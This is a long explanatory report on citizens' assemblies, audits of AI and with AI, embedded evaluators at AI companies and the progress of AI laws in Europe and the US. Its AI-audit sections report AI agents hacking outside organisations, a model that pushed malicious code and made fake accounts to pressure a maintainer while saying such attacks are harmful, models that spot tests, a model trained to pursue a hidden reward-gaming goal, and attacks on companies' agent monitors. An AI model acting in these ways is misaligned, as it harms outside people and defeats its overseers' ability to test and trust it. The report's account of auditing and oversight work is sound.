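Ireland is the best-known example of a country acting on the recommendations of citizens' assemblies. A convention of 66 residents chosen by lot, 33 politicians and a chairman met from 2012 to 2014 and supported same-sex marriage. An assembly of 99 residents and a judge then considered abortion, which the constitution banned in almost all cases. In 2017, 64 per cent of its voting members favoured allowing abortion for any reason, at least in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee studied the proposals, and in 2018 about 66 per cent of voters chose to lift the ban.

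President Emmanuel Macron set up France's climate convention after the "yellow vest" protests, which had started over a fuel tax, and promised to send its proposals "without filter" to a referendum, parliament or the ministries. The 150 members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three almost at once, and ministers and legislators weakened many others. In early 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

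| Assembly | Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2012–14 | Allow same-sex marriage | 62% of voters approved it in 2015 |
| Ireland, 2016–18 | Lift the constitutional ban on abortion | 66% of voters approved it in 2018 |
| Ireland, 2020–21 | Replace wording about women's duties in the home | 74% of voters rejected the government's version in 2024 |
| France, 2019–20 | End domestic flights where a train takes under four hours | Parliament set the threshold at two and a half hours |
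| France, 2019–20 | A 4% levy on large dividend payments | Macron rejected it |
| France, 2019–20 | Put climate protection in the constitution | The two chambers disagreed on the wording, so there was no referendum |

The results differed partly because Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum. Once the government had put a clear question to the public, the answer was binding and ministers could not weaken it. Most of the French proposals needed new laws, money or regulations, which gave industries and ministries many chances to object. The French members also had a much broader task. Given these differences, nobody can say how much of Ireland's success came from the design of its assemblies.

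Irish governments have been selective too. They have repeatedly put off a referendum on the first convention's recommendation to let citizens abroad vote for president. In the 2024 vote on care, the government proposed only that the state would "strive" to support carers, a weaker duty than the assembly had wanted.

More general figures look encouraging. A 2020 OECD report had follow-up information on 55 assemblies and similar bodies, and in about three quarters of these cases the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. But governments are probably more willing to report on assemblies they listened to, and many of the cases concerned local matters such as planning.

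Neither Ireland nor France asked an assembly to restrain the people who had convened it. The dividend levy came closest to challenging concentrated wealth, and it was among the first proposals to be dropped. To act as a check, an assembly would need the power to choose its own subjects or a guaranteed role in decisions that leaders want to control.

In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 residents has decided since 2019 which questions citizens' assemblies will consider, and the regional parliament must explain why if it rejects an assembly's recommendations. Because of that duty, the arrangement comes closer to holding parliament accountable than most assemblies do. Mongolia passed a law in 2017 that requires a random sample of citizens to deliberate before parliament considers amending the constitution. That April, 669 people met to discuss a package of amendments.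 Support for a second chamber of parliament fell sharply during the discussions, and the amendments that parliament passed in 2019 did not create one. Presidents usually evade term limits by amending the constitution, so other countries could use the same procedure to make evasion harder, although a president with a large majority could repeal it first.

### Assemblies on AI

Several assemblies have discussed AI, mostly to give advice. During Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, 60 residents chosen by lot met over three weekends and recommended how Europe should handle the technology. In Britain, 11 members of the public followed the events around the government's AI safety summit in November 2023 and published their own advice. No government had committed in advance to act on either group's work.

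Companies have run larger exercises. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to deliberate on how AI chatbots should behave. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. Anthropic later added one principle from this project, on respect for disability rights, to the rules it used to train its Claude 3 models.

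The public influenced a widely used product, but the company chose which of the public's principles to adopt. No assembly has yet forced an AI company to do something it didn't want to do.

Taiwan has gone furthest in connecting such a discussion to law. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected about 450 people from those who volunteered. They discussed fraudulent advertisements, many of which used fake videos of celebrities, in small online groups managed by software. In July the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers and share responsibility for losses from scams. The government already wanted to act against fraud, so the discussion may have sped up a law that was coming anyway.

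### AI as mediator

Deliberation is expensive because good discussion requires small groups and skilled moderators. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could do part of a moderator's work, using a system named the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines these predictions to choose the most promising drafts. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system writes a new version.

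More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after the process. The revised statements also gave critics in the minority more weight than their share of the group. Results were similar among about 200 people recruited by a specialist organisation to represent the British population.

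A preference of 56 per cent is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than trained professionals. Members of a group did not talk to each other, and the system did not check whether their claims were true, so they could all agree on a well-written statement that rested on a mistake. Many political disputes are also difficult because someone will lose money or power, however well a statement is worded.

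Since then, public bodies have mainly used AI to sort large numbers of comments. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them, and a Google tool summarised the results. George and Klaus describe a state programme, Engaged California, that uses Anthropic's Claude and other tools to help interpret residents' submissions. These exercises reach far more people than an assembly can. But people in Bowling Green chose to take part, so they did not represent the population in the way a lottery aims to, and most voted on ideas without discussing them.

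AI could also discourage people from taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found that they were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI than one moderated by people, and expected it to be worse. Those who already disliked AI were the most reluctant. George and Klaus report that women trust and use AI less than men do. An assembly with an AI mediator might therefore lose some of the people whom the lottery is meant to bring in.

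More ambitious uses of AI are still mostly proposals. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook whose contributors suggest systems that would check facts during a debate, track unresolved disagreements or help people turn their experiences into arguments. One chapter is about whether language models can hold a consistent view of a discussion and weigh its arguments as human participants do.

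An AI mediator also has power, because it selects which statement the group sees. A government that controlled the model could make it favour mild wording or leave out an awkward demand, and members would have trouble noticing because each sees only a small part of the discussion. Publishing the original comments alongside the summary would let outsiders check it. Auditors could run the same comments through other models, though these might have the same biases.

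### When each tool fails

Audits stop working when officials can predict them. Avis and colleagues describe audits in Puerto Rico that briefly reduced corruption when the reports came out just before an election, but the effect faded in later rounds. They note that politicians there could foresee the audits, whereas Brazilian mayors could not predict when the lottery would choose them. Audits also fail when findings don't amount to proof, when prosecutors and voters ignore them, or when the body being audited appoints the auditor and controls the records.

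Term limits fail when the president controls enough votes to amend the constitution and opponents cannot protest safely. Judges are little help if the president can dismiss them. In 2009 Niger's Constitutional Court ruled against President Mamadou Tandja's plan to stay on, so he dissolved the court and held a referendum anyway. Soldiers overthrew him the following February. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2023) links evading term limits to a greater risk of coups, though weak institutions could cause both.

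A citizens' assembly fails most easily, because a government can decline to convene one, give it a harmless question or ignore the answer. The government can also set the approval threshold so high that a proposal with majority support fails. In 2004 an assembly in the Canadian province of British Columbia recommended a new voting system, and the next year 57.7 per cent of voters supported it in a referendum. The government had required 60 per cent, so the old system stayed.

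## What audits of AI, and audits done with AI, have achieved

Audits of AI have a much shorter record than audits of mayors or village roads. Nobody has assigned them at random, as happened in Brazil and Indonesia, so the evidence comes from individual cases of what auditors found and whether a company or agency responded.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished AI models shortly before release. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because companies use models internally long before releasing them. In 2026 autonomous AI systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo says that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

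After the attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI. Six METR employees have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

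OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations and narrower terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Time | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No end date announced | Anthropic can remove agreed categories of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | OpenAI can ask for removals and must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
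| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run, then the company's monitoring | Two assessments | OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal calculations during training | Not stated | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

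Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to give them further access. In return, Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, which would discourage anyone who wanted to report a superior. OpenAI replied that no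 standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it falls short of the chief executive's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than oversight. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

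METR is more independent financially. It takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, and Anthropic doesn't pay it, though Anthropic did let METR use its models for free for the work. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Auditors can also have personal ties to the companies they audit. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that some METR staff have close friends at AI companies and that METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. The terms published a month later addressed some of the concerns about independence but not this one. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place in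 large banks, although a bank has no power to remove its examiners.

### What the evaluators have published

METR's first big report from inside Anthropic examined whether AI is speeding up AI research, a feedback loop that could let one developer get far ahead of its rivals.

METR spent eleven weeks estimating how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and holding around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

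METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but an outside expert who doubted those conclusions would have no way to check them.

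The access did expose a difference between what Anthropic had published and what it believed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from the models was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

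METR had been tougher on the previous report. In May 2026 it wrote of Anthropic's case that automated research posed very little risk, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR also examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, then approved which private information METR could disclose.

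Some outside findings have changed what companies do. Anthropic says that tests by American and British government institutes helped it strengthen its safeguards. In one case the testers found a general way around them, and the company redesigned the safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. METR's *Updates* list two exercises, each lasting three weeks, in which METR attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents and found new weaknesses in both. These are useful repairs, but a company can accept them much more easily than a finding that it should delay a profitable model. None of METR's published findings is known to have stopped a release or a training run.

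### The AI Security Institute's investigation of its own test

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The test ran with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. AISI says no harm resulted.

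AISI published its inquiry in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the scenario with changes to find out what had caused the attack. The model attacked just as often when they told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so an auditor who only asked it how it would behave could have reached the wrong conclusion. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

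Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also more often included remarks that they were being tested. The models may have become safer or better at recognising tests. The replays cannot fully separate these explanations, so the lower attack rate is only weak evidence of how the newer models would behave with a real target.

AISI was also investigating an incident in its own test, an awkward position for an auditor, but it published findings that embarrassed both itself and Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between July and September. In October TechCrunch reported that the company was cutting off its internal tests from the live internet, a real change in practice, but one that came after the models had reached other people's systems.

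### Secret loyalties and misuse by executives

None of the four OpenAI assessments includes a search for secret loyalties in its announced scope. METR's published work on Anthropic covers the pace of AI research and what models might do on their own, but it doesn't report a test for planted loyalties.

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI comes closest. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will look for models that try to undermine the mechanisms meant to control them or their successors. A model loyal to an outside spy might do that, but one loyal to the chief executive might never need to, because the chief executive could order changes to those mechanisms.

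For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then gave four teams three days to find it. The goal was to get high scores from the automated scoring systems used in training, even where those systems were wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The result supports demands for auditors to have deeper access, though these teams knew that something was hidden in the model and faced no opponent trying to mislead them.

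Misuse by a company's leaders has had even less attention. No evaluator has published a review of how a leading AI company's executives use its models. OpenAI's terms for assessors would make such a review difficult, because the company chooses which staff they may meet and disputes go to its executives before the board's safety committee. However, Transluce can take its concerns directly to the committee, which would be important if the executives were the ones misusing the models.

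### New York's law on hiring software

A few laws require companies to audit the AI they use to make decisions about people. The most studied is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

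The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software recommends 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law requires the employer to publish this ratio but does not require it to stop using the software, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

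For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for these audits. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to applicants. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only software that replaces or largely outweighs human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to it.

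The city did little to find violations. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. When the auditors called the city's helpline with questions about hiring software, three quarters of their calls went to the wrong place. Applicants rejected by software rarely know why, so a system that relies on complaints was likely to miss most violations.

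Regulators have achieved more when they carried out the audits themselves. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office audited several companies that make recruitment software and reported in 2024 that some tools let employers filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, while others guessed people's sex or ethnicity from their names. The office made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part.

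The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer regulator, could also impose a penalty. It investigated the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose shops had used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters and had wrongly flagged thousands of people. In December 2023, three years after the surveillance had ended, Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security for five years.

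### Welfare and police systems

National and city auditors have examined government AI and often found that nobody was checking it. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms used by the Dutch government, and only three met its basic requirements. One of the six that failed was the national police's system for predicting where crimes would happen, which the police had not tested for bias. Two years later the court counted 433 AI systems in central government. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of them, and only 5 per cent appeared in the public register of algorithms.

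An audit helped end Rotterdam's use of software that scored welfare recipients to decide whom to investigate for fraud. The city began using the software in 2017. In 2021 its own audit office warned that details such as a person's command of Dutch could stand in for ethnicity, and the city stopped using the software that year. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and reported in 2023 that being a woman or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score.

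Police forces have responded very differently to critical findings. In March 2019 the Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general examined a programme that gave people points for their criminal history and contact with officers, then directed patrols towards those with high scores, who were labelled chronic offenders. Nearly half of them had at most one arrest for violent crime. The department ended the programme within weeks.

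Chicago took much longer to act on an audit. In 2021 its inspector general reviewed about 50,000 alerts from ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones and software to detect gunfire, and found that only about 9 per cent had led to evidence of a gun crime. The audit gave critics a good argument, but the city stopped using the system only in September 2024, after voters had elected a mayor who campaigned against it.

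British police accepted a finding of bias in their facial-recognition software, then undid the remedy. In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory found that the software, used on the police's database of photographs, made more mistakes with images of women, younger people and Black people. Police chiefs ordered a stricter threshold for a match. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that they reversed the order after a month, because forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had dropped from 56 per cent to 14 per cent. Faced with this calibration dilemma, the police chose to catch more suspects and accept more false matches.

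Audits can also reveal that an agency has skipped a basic precaution. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported in 2023 that law enforcement agencies had run about 60,000 facial-recognition searches before they required any training. At the FBI, 10 of the 196 employees who had used one facial-recognition service had completed the training the bureau recommended.

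### Military AI and the Minab school

Published audits of military AI mostly concern how armed forces buy and manage it. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed contract management for Project Maven, which began as an effort to analyse drone footage with AI. In June 2023 GAO reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. Neither audit measured how often military AI picks the wrong target.

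In the first 24 hours of the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By November 26, the Pentagon had released no findings.

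Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision about a strike and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one.

An independent auditor could settle much of this with the system's records, which should show when the intelligence about the building was last updated, whether the software proposed the building as a target, who saw the warnings, and how long the person who approved the strike spent on it. If the intelligence was old, a human analyst might have made the same mistake. If officers approved hundreds of suggested targets after barely looking at them, the human decision that Amodei described was close to a formality. Outsiders cannot yet tell these explanations apart because the Pentagon, the body under suspicion,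 holds the evidence.

### AI that reads tenders and expense claims

Auditors have also used AI to examine governments, with more promising results but few measurements of accuracy. Since 2017, Brazil's federal audit court has used a system called Alice, which scans new government tenders every day, checks them for warning signs such as conditions that only one bidder could meet, and emails the auditors. They can then act before the government signs a contract, whereas traditional audits often uncover fraud after the money is gone.

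Brazilian officials credit Alice with helping to stop or change tenders worth billions of reais. The savings are likely smaller, because an agency that withdraws a suspicious tender for an MRI scanner usually still needs a scanner, and saves only the difference between the original price and what it eventually pays. Auditors might also have spotted some of the bad tenders without Alice.

Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, trained a model on Brazilian municipal budgets and the results of the country's audit lottery, then tested it on municipalities left out of the training data. In their simulations, auditors who followed the model would have found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as a lottery would, for the same number of audits. But the lottery worked partly because mayors could not predict it. If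 they learned which budget figures attracted auditors, they could move the theft elsewhere, so keeping some audits random would be sensible.

Rosie, the activists' software that checks Brazilian politicians' expenses, depends on people to act on what it flags. In early 2017 volunteers reviewed its flags and sent the lower house 629 complaints about 216 members, covering roughly R$380,000 in total. The sum is small, and the house itself had to decide whether to ask for the money back. Rosie could check the expenses only because the house publishes its members' claims. Odilla (2023), in *Bots against corruption*, examined 31 anti-corruption tools in Brazil and found that most of the government's own lacked transparency, while citizens' tools were hard to expand because they relied on open data.

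Ukraine's public bodies have had to buy through an online system called ProZorro since 2016, so the country has unusually open data. Dozorro, a monitoring project run by Transparency International Ukraine, asked 20 experts to judge about 3,500 tenders and trained software on their answers. In 2018 it reported that the software found 26 per cent more tenders with an unjustified winner than the existing warning rules did, and about four times as many with signs of collusion. These comparisons don't show how many of the flagged tenders were corrupt, or how many corrupt ones both methods missed.

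The journalist Yuriy Nikolov exposed Ukraine's biggest procurement scandal of the war in January 2023, when he revealed that the defence ministry had agreed to pay 17 hryvnias each for eggs that cost about 7 in Kyiv's shops. The contract was secret, so no software was checking it. A deputy minister resigned, and parliament soon required the ministry to publish some of its prices.

The largest savings on record come from governments using AI to catch people who steal from them. The US Treasury said that machine learning helped it prevent or recover $1 billion of cheque fraud in the year to September 2024. Savings like that give officials a much stronger reason to buy this technology than to buy software that would examine their own spending. No comparable savings have been published for that kind of software.

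### Developers, other firms and the state

Audits of AI developers have the most technical access but the least legal force. METR has seen unreleased models and private estimates that no government auditor is known to have examined, but only because Anthropic gave it access. New York's law, by contrast, gives the city legal power over every employer that uses covered software, but it requires little more from the auditor than a set of ratios and lets employers decide whether they need an audit.

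| Who is audited | Who decides what auditors see | What audits have changed | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Mostly the developer | Safeguards, monitoring and testing practices | Secret loyalties and misuse by executives |
| Firms that use AI | The firm in New York, the regulator elsewhere | Recruitment software and one chain's use of facial recognition | Software that firms say the law doesn't cover |
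| Governments | The law, except where secrecy applies | Several welfare and policing systems | Military and intelligence systems |

Public auditors have the strongest legal position because a welfare office or a city police force cannot normally refuse an audit. Unlike embedded evaluators, they have helped end whole systems. Their reach is weakest in the armed forces and security services, where AI could do the most to free a ruler from relying on other people.

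Auditors' jobs can also be at risk. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Pentagon. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

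## Whether checks can act in time

The ruling on the dismissed inspectors general came eight months after they lost their jobs. Even a check that reaches the right answer acts in time only if it corrects the abuse before the abuser's power becomes entrenched.

### A three-year correction

Suppose a government agency starts using AI to link location records to tax files, which is intrusive but legal. An auditor visits once a year. The practice could begin at any point between two visits, so on average it runs for six months before the auditor sees it. The auditor then takes six months to report, the legislature takes 18 months to pass a law against the practice, and officials need another six months to enforce the law. On average, stopping the practice takes three years.

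If the number of people in the linked files doubles every six months, it doubles six times in those three years and ends up 64 times as large. In general:

growth during correction = 2^(*T* ÷ *d*)

Here *T* is the correction time and *d* is the programme's doubling time. Continuous auditing would remove the first wait, but the programme would still grow 32-fold.

| Arrangement | Correction time | Growth if size doubles every 6 months | Growth if it doubles every year |
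|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit, then a new law | 3 years | 64-fold | 8-fold |
| Continuous audit, then a new law | 2.5 years | 32-fold | 5.7-fold |
| Annual audit, new law passed in 6 months | 2 years | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| Annual audit, law already in force | 1.5 years | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Continuous audit, law already in force | 1 year | 4-fold | 2-fold |

Saving half a year at any stage halves the final size. But continuous auditing can save only that much, while the legislature takes three times as long, so faster detection alone helps little when the decision causes most of the delay.

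The half-year difference between continuous and annual auditing could still matter. If the agency became too powerful to restrain once its programme had grown 50-fold, which would take about 2.8 years, continuous auditing would be four months early and annual auditing two months late. If 20-fold growth were enough, the agency would reach that point after 2.2 years and both would be too late. Nobody knows where such a threshold lies for any real government or company.

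### Where the arithmetic misleads

A share can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. A programme that covers 1 per cent of a population can double its coverage fewer than seven times before it covers everyone. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents had completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks handed to them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. That share doubled in seven months and can double only once more.

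Power can also change hands suddenly. A coup may succeed in a weekend, in which case even a one-month correction time is too long and only safeguards already in place can help.

The model's most important omission is that law can act in advance. When a legislature bans a practice before anyone adopts it, the years of debate come before the abuse and don't count towards correction time. The European Union did this with live facial recognition. But legislators have to foresee what they are banning. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a mapping of AI governance which found that regulators concentrate on systems already in use or about to be. By then, developers have made design choices that are hard to undo. The paper proposes checks and balances that adjust as AI systems gain influence, but doesn't test whether they would work faster.

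### Europe's AI Act since 2021

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and finished the law in May 2024. It entered into force that August, but its parts apply on different dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) list those dates.

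| Part of the law | Original date | Current date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | Unchanged | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | 4 years 3 months |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged | 5 years 3 months |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
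| Rules for high-risk AI inside products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | August 2030 | Unchanged | 9 years 3 months |
| Older AI in the EU's large databases | December 2030 | Unchanged | 9 years 8 months |

Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists biometrics and border control among the stand-alone high-risk systems. The large databases hold records such as visa and asylum applications. Governments' own systems therefore get some of the longest extensions, although these are the ones a ruler could most easily use against the public.

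The EU delayed the high-risk rules much faster than it had written them. The Commission proposed the delay on November 19, 2025, and the Council, which represents member governments, adopted it on June 29, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The delay took effect on July 27, six days before the rules were originally due to apply. Governments said they wanted to give companies more certainty and make Europe more competitive. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

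After a scandal in January 2026 over xAI's Grok producing sexualised images of real people, legislators added to the same package a ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent. The ban took effect on December 2, less than a year after the scandal. A narrow rule against something almost everyone condemns is much easier to agree on than a law about all of AI, so this is probably close to the fastest the EU can legislate.

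Enforcement of the EU's AI Act has only just begun. Makers of the most advanced models had to assess and reduce serious risks from August 2025, but the European Commission could not penalise them for another year, according to its page on its enforcement powers. In July 2026, days before that year ended, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Detection still depended on the company. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (quoted in 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

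On August 2 the Commission gained powers to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this remark as new in connection with actual incidents.

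By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. If it doesn't, the EU would have to start again with new legislation.

National regulators are further behind. Member states were supposed to name a contact point for AI supervision by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission of one. Once the high-risk rules apply, they will depend heavily on these regulators.

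### American states against Washington

The United States has no comparable federal law, so its states have passed their own. Colorado's governor signed one of the broadest in May 2024, to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it until June 30. On May 14, before it took effect, the governor signed a replacement that starts in January 2027.

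The replacement is weaker. It gives people some rights to an explanation, a correction or a human review, but EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that it exempts many industries and that only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Colorado will have taken more than two and a half years to get from its first law to a weaker, enforceable one.

Part of the pressure came from Washington. Congress twice declined to override state AI laws in 2025, first in a 99 to 1 Senate vote and then in December, when Republican leaders left the idea out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Trump signed his executive order on December 11, and the Justice Department's task force for suing states was operating by January 10, 2026, The Next Web (2026) reports.

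Suing takes time too. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* says that the Commerce Department must first identify a law, then the Justice Department must sue, and a judge must agree to block it. In April, xAI sued Colorado, arguing among other things that the state was compelling speech and regulating businesses beyond its borders. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that a federal court then paused enforcement.

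Such challenges don't always succeed. A judge refused xAI's request to block a California law on disclosing training data, and the company has appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Still, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that up to June 2026, the state laws that passed were modest and resembled existing industry practice, while the strictest bills failed.

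In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace the state laws with a national framework by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

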